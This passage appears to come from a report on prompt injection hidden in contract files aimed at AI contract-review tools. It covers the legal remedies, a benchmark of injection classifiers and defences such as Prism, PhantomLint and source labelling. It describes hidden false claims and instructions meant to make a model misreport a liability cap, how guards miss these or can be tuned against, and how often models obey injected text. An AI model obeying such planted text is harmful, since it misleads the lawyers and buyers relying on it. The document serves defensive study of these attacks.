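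The two court cases do not give a rate either. They came to light because the hidden text was an explicit command that left a visible gap or that a tool recognised. A short false claim in ordinary contract language might have gone undetected. Court files are also often public, and Koebler downloaded Elliott's filings and found the hidden text independently. Contracts are usually confidential. A buyer that found such text in a draft might prefer to use it in the negotiation or walk away, and any later dispute might go to private arbitration.

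Nobody can calculate how often suppliers hide instructions in drafts, because the number of drafts searched and the number of attempts missed are both unknown. The known cases are probably cruder than average, since crude attempts are the easiest to find.

### Whether hidden text can be a contract term

Under English law, a signature normally binds a person to a contract's terms even if they have not read them. In *L'Estrange v F. Graucob Ltd* (1934), a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading a clause in small print. When the machine did not work, the clause defeated her claim. The court recognised an exception for fraud and misrepresentation.

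That small print was on the page, but the licence terms in *Specht v. Netscape* (2002) were visible only to users who scrolled down past a download button. A US federal appeals court applying California law held that the users had not agreed to the terms, because a reasonably prudent person would not have noticed them. A sentence in a file's keywords field is harder to find than text lower down a web page, so the same reasoning should exclude it. Neither case concerned text hidden in a file, and a supplier could try to argue that a signature covers everything the file contains.

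In the attack on clause 14, the supplier would not want to make that argument, because its hidden text denies that there is a cap and would undermine the cap if it counted as a term. The supplier wants the buyer's model to base its output on the hidden text and the court to enforce the visible clause. The buyer has signed a contract containing clause 14, so under the rule in *L'Estrange* it needs to show misrepresentation or fraud to avoid being bound by the clause.

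### Misrepresentation and mistake

A misrepresentation is a false statement that induces someone to enter a contract. In England and the United States, the victim may be able to cancel the contract, and a victim of fraud can also claim damages. A hidden sentence stating that the contract contains no cap is plainly false, but the supplier would have two main answers to a misrepresentation claim.

The supplier could first argue that the buyer had only to read clause 14. English case law supports both sides. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a buyer had been misled about the income of a solicitor's practice and could have learned the truth from papers he was offered. The Court of Appeal still let him out of the contract. In *Peekay v ANZ* (2006), an investor relied on a bank employee's inaccurate description of a product and then signed accurate terms without reading them. The same court held him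 to what he had signed. The supplier would cite *Peekay*, and the buyer would reply that the supplier had tried to keep it from finding the accurate term.

American law is divided on the same point. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts summarizes the law, and US courts often follow it although it is not legislation. Under section 172, a victim's carelessness usually does not defeat a misrepresentation claim. Many state courts nevertheless reject claims by people who relied on a statement that their signed contract contradicted.

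The supplier's second answer would be that it made no statement to the buyer, because only a machine read the text. US law already covers statements passed on by another person. Under section 533 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who lies to one person, intending or expecting the substance to reach another, can be liable to the second. Applying this rule to a model that repeats a hidden claim in its answer would arguably extend it only slightly, but the law on this point is not settled.

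Under English criminal law, section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. The section expressly includes representations submitted to a system or device. The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone was deceived, so a supplier who hid a false claim in a Word file for the buyer's model to read could commit the offence even if the model ignored it.

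A hidden instruction is less obviously a misrepresentation because it is not a statement of fact. It may still count as one under section 160 of the contracts Restatement, which treats an action intended to keep someone from learning a fact as equivalent to a statement that the fact does not exist. In *Gordon v Selico* (1986), an English court similarly held that covering up dry rot in a flat before a sale was a fraudulent misrepresentation. An instruction to leave clause 14 out of a summary is also meant to conceal, although the clause itself remains visible.

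The buyer could also rely on mistake. A party usually bears the consequences of its own misunderstanding, but it may escape them if the other side knew of it. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), an English seller quoted a price per pound for hare skins when it meant per piece. The court refused to enforce the deal because the buyer must have realised the error. Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a mistaken party may be able to cancel the contract if the mistake was serious enough and the other side caused it or had reason to know of it. A supplier that planted text to produce the mistake would have trouble denying either.

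In *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985), an American case with similar facts, a company dismissed one of its own lawyers and asked him to sign a release of his legal claims. He secretly reworded the release to preserve some of them and made the new version look like the original. The company signed without noticing. A federal appeals court upheld an order restoring the wording the company thought it was signing, even though the company had failed to reread the document. The supplier in our example has not altered any visible wording, however, so a court would have less of a basis for rewriting clause 14.

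Cancelling the contract may also be a poor remedy for a buyer that has already used the components and suffered a large loss. It would probably prefer damages, but to get them it would have to prove that the hidden text caused the wrong answer. The supplier could blame an ordinary error, since Yadav and Gurugubelli found that models also miss clauses in contracts that have not been tampered with. The buyer could respond by running the contract through the same system many times with and without the hidden text, much as Li did. That would work only if the buyer had kept the original file and the vendor had not changed the product since.

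A buyer that discovers the hidden text before signing has not been misled, so it generally has no claim for misrepresentation, however dishonest the supplier was. Elliott's failed attempt was enough for a sanction because the court was protecting its own proceedings. In a negotiation, the consequences of a failed attempt would have to come from criminal law or the rules that govern lawyers.

### Duties of the lawyer who sends the file

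US states adopt their own versions of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third party, and Rule 8.4(c) forbids dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation. Rule 8.4(c) applies more easily to a hidden instruction because it does not require a false statement. Rule 1.2(d) forbids lawyers from helping a client commit fraud, so a client's request would not excuse the hidden text.

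In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code forbids solicitors to mislead or attempt to mislead clients, the court or others. "Others" would include the buyer, and because the code covers attempts, a solicitor could face discipline even if the buyer's model ignored the hidden text. The code also forbids solicitors to be complicit in a client's misleading conduct.

No decision cited here applies these rules to hidden text in a contract, but applying them looks straightforward when the lawyer knew about the text. Smith raises the difficult case, in which a solicitor passes on a client's file without knowing what it contains. Rule 4.1 requires knowledge, so a lawyer who was only careless has not broken it. The rules also do not apply to a supplier that prepares its own draft without a lawyer.

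### Duties of the lawyer who receives it

The buyer's lawyer also has duties, and the buyer may recover its loss more easily from its own lawyer than from the supplier. Model Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to be competent, and under its official commentary they should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA's ethics committee advised that lawyers who use generative AI must verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who asks an AI tool about the liability cap in a major supply contract would probably need to check the answer against the contract itself.

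In commentary on the Connecticut case, Harris Beach Murtha warns that a hidden command in an opponent's document could skew an AI summary without any sign of why, and Mondaq advises litigants to watch for such text in their own clients' documents as well. This advice from practitioners may influence what courts come to expect of a careful lawyer, but it does not yet establish that a lawyer who fails to look for hidden text is negligent.

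A lawyer who does want to look may face an older rule. In the 2000s, several US bar associations considered whether lawyers may examine the metadata in files they receive from the other side, and they disagreed:

- The ABA concluded in Formal Opinion 06-442 (2006) that the Model Rules do not specifically prohibit it.
- The New York State Bar Association had said in Opinion 749 (2001) that lawyers may not use technology to examine such data surreptitiously.
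- The Alabama State Bar took a similar view to New York's in 2007.
- The District of Columbia Bar, also in 2007, prohibited it only where the lawyer actually knows that the other side sent the metadata by accident.

These opinions are advisory and concern confidential information that a sender has failed to remove. A supplier that plants an instruction for the buyer's model has sent it on purpose and has no confidentiality to protect, so the reason for the stricter opinions does not apply. But the lawyer cannot know what a hidden field contains before looking, and it may hold the supplier's private notes on price. Under Model Rule 4.4(b), a lawyer who finds information that the other side evidently sent by accident must promptly tell the sender.

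## Tests of classifiers that screen contracts for injected instructions

A contract review system can run a guard on the extracted text before its main model reads it. If the supplier's text contains an instruction to report that there is no liability cap, the guard should flag the file so that the buyer's lawyer can examine it closely. Heimann and colleagues published what appears to be the first test of guards on legal contracts. They concluded that none of the eleven they tried was usable, because each flagged too many harmless contracts or missed too many attacks. General-purpose language models did much better when asked to look for the same attacks.

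### How the benchmark works

All eleven guards have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Each guard gives a passage of text a score from 0 to 1 and by default flags it if the score is about 0.5 or higher. Because the guards can process only a limited amount of text at once, Heimann and colleagues cut the contracts into passages of 512 tokens, or 2,048 for two guards whose vendors recommend that length. They counted a contract as flagged if the guard flagged any passage in it.

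Under this rule, a small error rate per passage produces a larger one per contract. The median contract had 13 passages of the shorter length. A guard that wrongly flagged 1% of passages would flag about 12% of harmless contracts of that length, if its errors were independent.

To measure false positives, the researchers ran the guards on two sets of unaltered contracts. One contained 683 private contracts from a live contract review service, nearly half of them for software subscriptions. The other was the full public CUAD set of 510 contracts, which companies had filed with the US securities regulator.

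The detection test used 60 contracts from each set, with one text inserted at a time. Inserting each of the nine instruction templates into each contract produced 540 altered contracts per set. All the instructions concerned one review question, whether the contract promises measurable service levels.

They also inserted two harmless texts as controls: an ordinary clause about sending notices, and a request that any AI reviewer include the contract's effective date in its answers. If a guard's score rises as much for these as for the attacks, the guard is responding to the edit rather than to its purpose.

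The main measure of detection is the paired AUC. AUC is normally the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains for medical tests. The paired version compares each altered contract only with its own original. A value of 1 means the altered version always scored higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

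The pairing matters because some guards' scores depend far more on the contract than on the inserted text. For one guard, ProtectAI v2, the choice of contract accounted for 97.6% of the variation in scores on the private set, and the choice of inserted text accounted for none of it.

A guard can have a high paired AUC and still not be useful, because it could score every altered contract slightly above its original yet flag both or neither.

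### What the guards flagged

Each table cell gives the result for the private set first, then the public set. The last column shows how many altered contracts a guard catches when its threshold allows 1% false positives. Some of the lowest values in that column are unstable because those guards give many contracts nearly the same top score.

| Guard | False positive rate at default setting | Paired AUC, attacks | Paired AUC, harmless insertions | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
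|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.513 / 0.493 | 0.550 / 0.504 | 0.4% / 0.2% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% / 2.35% | 0.504 / 0.506 | 0.500 / 0.479 | 0.7% / 3.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.02% / 0.20% | 0.729 / 0.656 | 0.625 / 0.525 | 21.3% / 23.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 4.98% / 4.12% | 0.648 / 0.682 | 0.442 / 0.458 | 2.8% / 2.0% |
| PIGuard | 8.64% / 11.96% | 0.700 / 0.795 | 0.533 / 0.546 | 4.6% / 31.3% |
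| Horizon Labs | 15.37% / 11.76% | 0.898 / 0.888 | 0.833 / 0.729 | 38.0% / 31.5% |
| Prompt Guard 1 (86M) | 17.42% / 6.08% | 0.702 / 0.652 | 0.546 / 0.475 | 2.8% / 23.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% / 42.55% | 0.369 / 0.519 | 0.358 / 0.500 | 0.0% / 2.0% |
| TestSavant | 78.62% / 78.04% | 0.476 / 0.646 | 0.442 / 0.567 | 1.3% / 6.3% |
| deepset | 91.36% / 100.00% | 0.828 / 0.588 | 0.717 / 0.567 | 1.7% / 2.0% |
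| DistilBERT | 92.39% / 100.00% | 0.681 / 0.563 | 0.354 / 0.463 | 0.0% / 3.0% |

The last four guards in the table would flag so many ordinary contracts that a firm would soon ignore the warnings. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless contract in either set, but its paired AUC is about 0.5, no better than chance, so the lack of a flag is not evidence that a contract is safe.

Horizon Labs, whose developers trained it on injections in documents, has the highest paired AUC. But on the private contracts its value for harmless insertions is 0.833, close to the 0.898 for attacks, so much of its apparent skill is sensitivity to any change. (The paper's discussion puts the best guard at 0.814, which matches neither value for Horizon Labs in its own results table.)

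On the private set, ProtectAI v2 and TestSavant performed below chance, meaning inserting an attack lowered the score more often than it raised it. Harmless insertions had almost the same effect. This may be because any added text moves the boundaries between passages, which changes which text the classifier processes together.

Heimann and colleagues compared the guards with a much simpler method, five text patterns that match well-known attack phrases. They wrote the patterns from published examples before scoring any contracts. The patterns flagged two of the 683 private contracts and none of the public ones. They caught 22.2% of the altered contracts, the share that two of the nine templates would produce. Every guard that caught more attacks than the patterns also raised more false alarms. The patterns are still inadequate, because they miss more than three-quarters of the attacks and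 a supplier can avoid known phrases.

The best guard also changed with the review question. When the researchers rewrote the same attacks to concern confidentiality, PIGuard came first, with a paired AUC of 0.884, while Horizon Labs fell to 0.793 and ProtectAI v2 rose from 0.369 to 0.765. A vendor that tests guards on only one kind of clause could therefore choose the wrong one for another. A newer version is not a safe choice either, because ProtectAI v2 flagged about a hundred times as many private contracts as v1.

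### Why guards fail on contracts

Classifiers that screen for injected instructions look for commands, but contracts contain many legitimate ones. *InjecGuard* (2024) had already found a related weakness in short prompts. ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard flagged a harmless sentence because it contained the word "ignore", which is common in attacks. The paper calls this over-defence and attributes it to a shortcut the models learn in training, which is to classify text directly from certain trigger words.

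Heimann and colleagues built 504 test sentences that varied in what they asked for, whom they addressed, and how they were worded. Opening a sentence with "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof" raised the score from the classifier ProtectAI v2 almost as much as opening it with a classic attack phrase, which may explain many of its false alarms on contracts. Most other classifiers hardly reacted to legal wording.

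Deepset and DistilBERT flagged nearly every fragment cut from the middle of ordinary contracts once the fragments reached 16 to 24 tokens, which is shorter than a typical contract sentence. PDF extraction had broken words apart in most of the contracts, but this damage explained only about 3% of the variation in the classifiers' scores, so cleaner text from a Word file would probably not help much.

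The results for the 504 sentences also show why the guards miss attacks. A guard that detected a sentence's purpose would flag harmful requests and pass harmless ones, whatever their wording. Wolf Defender came closest, flagging harmful sentences 27.9 percentage points more often than harmless ones. For the other ten guards the gap was at most 13.6 points, and Horizon Labs flagged harmless sentences slightly more often than harmful ones. Wording had a much larger effect. Starting a sentence with a familiar attack phrase raised the larger Prompt Guard 2's average score by 0.90 on a 0-to-1 scale. In seven of the eleven guards, a feature that should have raised the score lowered it.

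ProtectAI v1 flagged 29 of 280 harmful sentences, and 28 of those made the same kind of request. To test whether the classifiers recognised that request or only its phrasing, the researchers had another company's model, GPT-6 Astra Light, write new attacks without seeing their templates. These attacks concerned four other questions, including one about liability caps. ProtectAI v1 and PIGuard did far worse on the new phrasing, which suggests that they had been matching particular words.

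A guard can miss an attack in a contract even if it recognises the same attack in isolation. It gives each passage a single score, and a 45-word sentence fills roughly an eighth of a 512-token passage. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of four bluntly worded attacks on their own, but 2% of the contracts into which the researchers inserted those three. Shorter passages might make such attacks easier to detect, but there would be more passages to score and so more chances of a false alarm. They also wouldn't help detect the attacks that most guards scored low even in isolation.

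Training data may explain much of this pattern. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors, many of them also in the contract benchmark, on the records and messages that AI agents receive from their tools. Liu found that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training examples. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in a benchmark of emails, tables and code at a 1% false positive rate, but its training data included 1,116 inputs from that benchmark. It caught only 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks.

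Training a classifier on an attack's text did not help it detect that attack when the surrounding text was new. On customer-service records, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the attacks whose text was in its training data and 55.8% of the others.

The two studies together show that a classifier's good score on other material poorly predicts its performance on contracts. At a 1% false-positive rate, Wolf Defender caught 73.8% and 90.8% of the attacks in Liu's two agent benchmarks but under 3% in either set of contracts. Horizon Labs wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless agent records but 15.37% of the private contracts. Part of this difference in false positives arises because a contract contains many passages, while a tool's reply is usually short. A vendor that relies on published scores would still get a much weaker filter than it expects.

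Instead of using a separate guard, developers can train the main model to resist injections, but this may also create shortcuts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that such training leads models to suppress the later parts of a prompt, even when all of it is harmless. The paper did not test contracts, but a similar effect could make a contract review model ignore genuine clauses.

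### Asking a language model to screen the text

Heimann and colleagues asked two general-purpose models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 and the smaller, cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, whether each of the same passages contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. The models were told to flag a passage only if it met two conditions, one about the target of an instruction and the other about its effect.

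Opus flagged no unaltered contracts and had a paired AUC of 1.000 on both the private and public sets, meaning it scored every altered contract above its original. Haiku had a paired AUC of 0.982 on the private set and 0.969 on the public set, and it flagged 1.67% and 5.00% of the unaltered contracts, respectively. On the 504 test sentences, Opus flagged harmful requests 97.9 percentage points more often than harmless ones, and Haiku 94.3 points more often.

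Haiku's one serious weakness was that it flagged 80% of the private contracts containing the harmless request about the effective date. It had flagged few harmless requests when they stood alone, and the paper does not explain the difference. Such errors would become more frequent as clauses that legitimately address AI reviewers become more common.

The researchers then tested a cascade in which Haiku screens every passage and Opus checks only the ones Haiku flags. On 60 private contracts, this removed all the false positives, including those caused by the harmless request, and still caught 90.0% of the attacks. It cost 6.5 times less than using Opus on every passage, and only 0.02 cents per contract more than Haiku alone. A simpler remedy, accepting Haiku's verdict only when its reported confidence was at least 95%, caught 84.4% of the attacks and still flagged 65% of the contracts with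 the harmless request.

A cascade in which Opus reviews Haiku's flags cannot recover anything Haiku misses, so one attack in ten still reached the main model. It may also weaken the protection against scope claims, such as a statement that a side letter governs liability. Both Claude models caught some of these, but Opus applied the test more strictly and caught fewer, so it presumably dismisses some of Haiku's correct flags.

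The results depend on what the model is asked to find. Liu prompted two smaller models to judge whether a tool's output tried to make an assistant do something the user had not requested. At a 1% false positive rate, the models caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on agents. But in another benchmark, one of them caught only 1% of the attacks that tried to change the answer to the user's own question, as the attack on clause 14 does. Liu's prompt asked about actions, and Liu did not try other wordings. Zhang and colleagues studied résumés with hidden text that mostly contained no commands. The detector that found only 7% of this text similarly asked a reasoning model whether the text contained an injection.

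Heimann and colleagues wrote both the nine attack templates and the definition that the Claude models applied, which probably favours those models. Their employer sells AI contract review (Ivo, 2026), so it has an interest in showing that vendors can manage these attacks. Other researchers can check much of the work, because the team tested the guards on public contracts as well as private ones and released its inserted texts and prompts.

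### What the error rates mean for a law firm

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 contracts in a year, and one of them contains an injected instruction. At PIGuard's false-positive rate of 8.64% on the private contracts, the firm would get about 86 false alarms. If PIGuard also flagged the altered contract, the lawyers would have about 87 files to investigate, and they might check less carefully after the first few dozen.

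A stricter threshold would give the firm fewer contracts to investigate, but it would also catch fewer altered ones. At a 1% false positive rate, the firm would get about ten false alarms. PIGuard caught only 4.6% of the altered private contracts at that rate, so the firm would probably miss the guilty supplier.

A classifier with no false positives in a test may still produce some in use. The rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* sets out for medical trials, puts the upper 95% confidence limit for an event's true rate at about 3/*n* when the event never occurs in *n* cases. For a classifier with no false positives in 683 contracts, that limit is 3/683, or 0.44%, which is about four false alarms per 1,000 contracts. This assumes that the firm's contracts resemble those in the test.

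The upper limit on Opus's false positive rate may be higher. According to the paper, all its false positive rates cover every contract in each set, but no whole number of contracts out of 683 gives Haiku's 1.67%, and none out of 510 gives its 5.00%. These rates match one and three contracts out of 60. If the researchers also ran Opus on 60 contracts per set, its zero on the private set is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Even at that rate, Opus would be far better than most of the guards.

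The harm from a false alarm depends on what the product does after flagging a contract. If it refuses to review the contract, the lawyer can't use the tool on that file. Heimann and colleagues recommend alerting a lawyer instead, though they accept that people learn to ignore frequent alerts. They also warn that companies with long or heavily formatted contracts may get worse service for reasons unrelated to risk.

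### Text that a guard has no reason to flag

A guard receives only the extractor's output, so if the extractor drops the formatting, the guard can classify a hidden sentence only by its words. Heimann and colleagues excluded text hidden by formatting from their study because they consider it a problem for the software that prepares the document. Li's Prism, one attempt at such software, reconstructs from the file what a human reader would see.

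They also left out bare false claims. Li argues that injection detectors will miss hidden claims because they search for instructions, but did not run any guard on the test files. The benchmark's results for scope claims are consistent with Li's argument. Three of the guards flag almost any sentence tested alone. The other eight gave every scope claim a score of 0.009 or less, even with no contract around it.

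Heimann and colleagues suggest catching false claims by checking each answer against the text it cites. That works only if the check uses the page as Word shows it. If the supplier hides a sentence stating that its liability is unlimited, and the model cites it, a program that searched the extracted text for that sentence would find it and confirm the wrong answer.

A guard and the main model can also receive different text. A vendor might screen the output of a simple extractor, then let an agent open the Word file and read its comments and properties directly. Anything the extractor dropped would reach the agent unscreened. No published test covers this arrangement.

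The attack texts in the benchmark were also fixed in advance. Liu notes that an attacker who knew which detector was in use would lower the detection rates further. A supplier could download any of the eleven guards and revise the attack text until the guard passed it. This would be harder with the cascade, because the supplier would need to know which models the vendor had chosen and what prompt it gave them. But Heimann and colleagues published their prompt, so a vendor that copied it would lose part of that advantage.

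## Removing, revealing or labelling hidden content

A guard classifies text by its wording, so it will probably miss a false sentence about a liability cap if the sentence is written in ordinary contract language. Other defences compare the text the model receives with the page a person sees. A hidden sentence about the cap is then a discrepancy whatever it claims, because the model receives it but the lawyer can't see it.

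### How Prism reconstructs the page

Li designed Prism to give a model only the text that a person would see. The Office standard settles most questions of display, such as whether a run is visible, so a program can usually answer them from the file without drawing the page. Li writes *C*(*f*) for the text that Prism reconstructs from a file *f*:

*C*(*f*) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(*f*)))))

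The operations run from the inside out:

1. *Atoms* collects the units of content, such as runs of text, spreadsheet cells and text boxes. It looks beyond the main text, so it picks up the footers and footnotes that some extractors drop.
2. *Visible* removes the units that the default view hides. These include runs marked hidden, text in the page's colour, and headers or footers that no page uses. If the file stores the same content twice, once for current programs and once for older ones, Prism keeps only the current version.
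3. *Display* converts stored values into the form that appears on screen. This matters mostly in spreadsheets, where the stored and displayed values may differ.
4. *Order* arranges the units. Ordinary paragraphs follow their sequence in the file, and Prism estimates where Word's floating text boxes belong.
5. *Serialize* joins the units into continuous text for the model.

Suppose the supplier has added to clause 14 a sentence denying the cap, in a run marked hidden. Prism drops the sentence in the second step and passes on the visible clause. Prism also removes a hidden prefix before joining the runs, so the model receives the same word that the lawyer reads.

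The file does not always determine the layout. For example, the position of a floating box can depend on the program that draws the page. Prism sends such cases to a slower component, the render oracle, which draws the document with two programs, LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look. A vision model then reads both images. Prism uses the order of the text if the two readings agree on it, and otherwise marks the passage as ambiguous. Even when they agree, the order could be wrong, because both programs could make the same mistake and Word might lay out the page differently.

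### How well Prism works

Li tested Prism on the 28 additional files that had misled three models in all 84 answers. Prism recovered what a human reader sees in every file, and the models gave no misleading answers when given its text. On the marker documents from the extractor tests, Prism output nothing from the 17 invisible channels in the Word and Excel files and recovered all ten visible Word channels. Li does not list the 17 invisible channels, so the result does not establish how Prism treats resolved comments or property fields.

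To measure false alarms, Li ran Prism on 193 harmless files from the test collection of Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents. Prism flagged five, or 2.6%. Two were among the 54 Word files, a sample so small that the true rate for such files could be as high as about 13%. In several of the flagged files, Prism had correctly detected text that a reader would not see, but the text was not an attack. A law firm can expect more such alarms, because harmless hidden text is fairly common in ordinary Word files.

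Most contracts can be processed quickly. Reconstructing the text takes about 0.5 milliseconds per file on average, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown. The render oracle takes about 12 seconds per file. About 21% of the Word documents in Li's sample had a text box or text in a drawing and might need it. If contracts were similar, rendering for 1,000 drafts would take at most about 42 minutes.

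Prism is weakest where legibility depends on how a program draws the page. Some text is technically visible but too small or faint for a person to read, and the standard doesn't define when text becomes unreadable. Li found that such text could get past the part of Prism that reads only the file, but did not test whether the render oracle would catch it. Visible text might also manipulate the vision model that reads the images, a risk Li leaves to future work. Li designed both the attacks and the defence, and no independent test of Prism seems to exist.

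A vendor can use Prism to replace the product's extractor, so that the model never receives the hidden text, or to check the existing extractor's output and report any differences. Replacement protects the answer about clause 14, but the buyer may never learn that the supplier tried to influence it. With a report, the lawyer learns of the attempt, which could matter more to the deal than the cap. Li recommends using Prism as a check with coding agents, since they choose their own tools for opening files and could bypass a replacement extractor.

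### Comparing the text with an image of the page

Murray's detector, PhantomLint, searches each block of extracted text for passages that resemble known instructions to a model. When it finds one, it makes an image of that part of the page and runs optical character recognition on it. If the suspicious words are missing from the recognised text, PhantomLint reports them as hidden. This works however the author hid them, because the test checks only whether the words appear on the page.

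| Test documents | Result |
|---|---|
| 26 made for the test, covering nine ways to hide text | Found the hidden instruction in all 26 |
| 113 real documents with hidden instructions | Found the hidden instruction in all 113 |
| 6 real documents with visible instructions | Flagged none |
| 3,257 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference | Flagged 3, all false alarms |

The perfect score on real documents is little evidence that PhantomLint can find hidden text with unfamiliar wording. Murray found most of the documents by searching the web for well-known attack phrases, and PhantomLint's default list contains similar phrases. The test therefore shows that the image comparison works once the software has found a suspicious phrase. A false claim that a side letter governs liability resembles nothing on the list, which concerns reviews of papers and job applications, so PhantomLint would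 probably never compare that claim with the page. A version that compared every sentence would avoid this problem, but it would misread more harmless text and take longer than the existing version, which already averaged 68 seconds per conference paper.

PhantomLint reads PDFs and web pages. Murray suggests converting Word files to PDF first, but the conversion can remove text marked hidden. PhantomLint might then pass the PDF, and the lawyer might upload the original .docx file with the hidden text still in it. To avoid this, the lawyer would have to upload the PDF that PhantomLint checked.

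Thienpreecha and Subramanian provide further evidence that software should inspect the file before an extractor discards its formatting. They generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. On a balanced set of 1,946 files, a detector that used both the file's structure and its text classified 95.9% correctly. Prompt Guard, which received only the extracted text, missed many attacks, and detectors that used only the structure also performed poorly. The PDFs were artificial one-page documents, so the figures do not apply to Word contracts.

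Thomson Reuters says CoCounsel reads every imported Word and PDF file using optical character recognition. If so, this should remove hidden claims as well as hidden instructions, but the company publishes no test results. PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before reading them so that it doesn't pick up text too faint for people to see. Thomson Reuters does not say whether CoCounsel does anything similar.

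Thomson Reuters also argues that software should show suspicious text to a person and let that person decide. But the process it describes would drop a hidden sentence about clause 14 without telling the lawyer.

### What Word's Document Inspector removes

Microsoft built the Document Inspector for people about to share a file, but recipients can also run it in Word for Windows. It searches by category and offers to remove everything in a category at once. The last column of the table below is an inference about a contract under negotiation.

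| Category | What the tool finds and removes | What the buyer's lawyer could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and revisions | Comments, tracked-change marks, version information and ink notes | The supplier's explanations and the record of what changed |
| Document properties | Summary, statistics and custom properties, usernames and the template name | Reference numbers and clues about who wrote the draft |
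| Headers, footers and watermarks | Text in headers and footers, and watermarks | A version date, a "draft" mark or a term in the footer |
| Hidden text | Text with Word's hidden font setting | Optional wording, or evidence of an attack |
| Custom XML | Data stored with the document | Data behind the template's fields |
| Invisible content | Objects formatted as invisible | Probably little that the lawyer needs |

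The tool misses objects underneath other objects, as well as white text on a white page. Microsoft's list for Word also omits alternative text, field codes and document variables. A clean result therefore covers only some of the places where a supplier could put a false statement.

In 2014, Kraynak, a program manager on Microsoft's Office team, described an update that added checks for embedded documents and macros. He warned that the tool could not replace legal review. He also suggested converting documents to a format such as PDF so that the reader would see everything the file contains. However, 89 of the real documents in which Murray found hidden instructions were PDFs.

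Microsoft says that Word for Mac has no Document Inspector, although users can open the document properties themselves, and that Word for the web cannot display those properties. According to Microsoft's *Use the Document Inspector*, the company does not support automatic removal of hidden information from signed or protected documents. This could matter in a negotiation if the supplier locks the draft to control how the buyer edits it.

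Microsoft recommends running Document Inspector on a copy of the file, because Word cannot always restore what the tool removes. If a buyer suspects the supplier of hiding content, working on a copy also preserves the evidence in the original.

### Why deletion can hide what the lawyer needs

Suppose the supplier's draft has an open comment beside clause 14, offering to double the cap if the buyer accepts longer delivery times. If a firm deletes all comments before uploading the draft, the model doesn't receive this offer, and the lawyer may never see it if the cleaned copy becomes the working draft. Tracked changes are just as useful, because only they show the lawyer and the model that the supplier added the cap in the latest round.

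A vendor could instead delete only what the lawyer cannot see. This would remove hidden text and property fields but keep open comments and tracked insertions. The rule works less well for resolved comments, because they may record why the parties settled on the current wording, and a lawyer who asks for the history of clause 14 needs them.

The vendor could also keep this material and label it. The model would receive a resolved comment with a note giving its source and author and stating that Word does not show it by default. A good answer would then state that clause 14 contains a cap and that the supplier claimed otherwise in a resolved comment. If the vendor deleted the comment instead, the lawyer would learn only about the cap.

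The label would have to distinguish facts that the vendor can verify from those that the supplier controls. The product can confirm that a comment came from the uploaded file and is marked as resolved, but it can't verify the author's name, because the supplier prepared the file that stores it. It is therefore safer for the label to say that the comment came from the supplier's file than to present the author's name as fact.

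### Whether models respect source labels

Labelling works only if the model gives labelled text the intended weight. The simplest method, often called spotlighting, marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey instructions in it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains formally why marking does not guarantee security. Because different texts remain different after marking, for any way a model could react to the original texts, there is a possible model that reacts the same way to the marked versions. The method is secure if the model obeys no instructions inside the marks, but the proof has to assume this.

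Experiments confirm that real models only partly meet this assumption. In *PARSE*, Pai (2026) placed injected instructions, worded to match each field, in 122 extracts from real professional documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 25.4% of them without a defence and 18.9% with marks around the document. Among the 25 legal documents, all US federal regulations, the rate fell from 24% to 20%, a difference of one document. The overall reduction was not statistically significant after Pai corrected for making seven comparisons. Paraphrasing the document had almost no effect on the attacks, and the model completed fewer of its legitimate tasks.

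Results also vary between models. *AgentShield* (2026) reports that marking untrusted text had inconsistent effects and in one case made attacks more successful. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed set succeeded against this marking, but attacks adapted to it succeeded much more often.

These studies tested instructions, whereas a hidden claim about clause 14 leaves the model to choose between two conflicting statements. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied this kind of choice by giving 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting descriptions of fictional people, places and organisations. They measured how the models' answers changed when each description had a named source. Most of the models favoured government and newspaper sources over individuals and social media users, so the labels did affect their answers.

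Two findings by Schuster and colleagues are less reassuring for contracts. Every model gave more weight to a statement with a named source than to one marked as having no source available. If a vendor attached an author's name to the supplier's comment but left clause 14 unlabelled, the label could strengthen the false claim, so it would be better to label both and identify clause 14 as part of the agreement. Repeating a statement from a less credible source could also reverse a model's preference for the more credible one, so a product that extracts the same hidden claim twice should pass it on only once. The study used multiple-choice questions and somewhat older models, and its findings may apply less directly to a contract in which the clause and the comment both come from the supplier.

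Models can also misread the labels. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that models sometimes mistake an attacker's text for trusted information, such as a comment author's name, and that most existing defences don't prevent this.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. Its system ranks sources by trust, from the operator's instructions down to web content. Before the model answers, the system rewrites less trusted text as factual statements without commands, then labels each block with its rank. With Gemma 4 26B, the share of attacks that failed rose from 27% to 94%. It was 87% when the attacker adapted to the defence. The quality of answers to harmless requests fell by about 4%.

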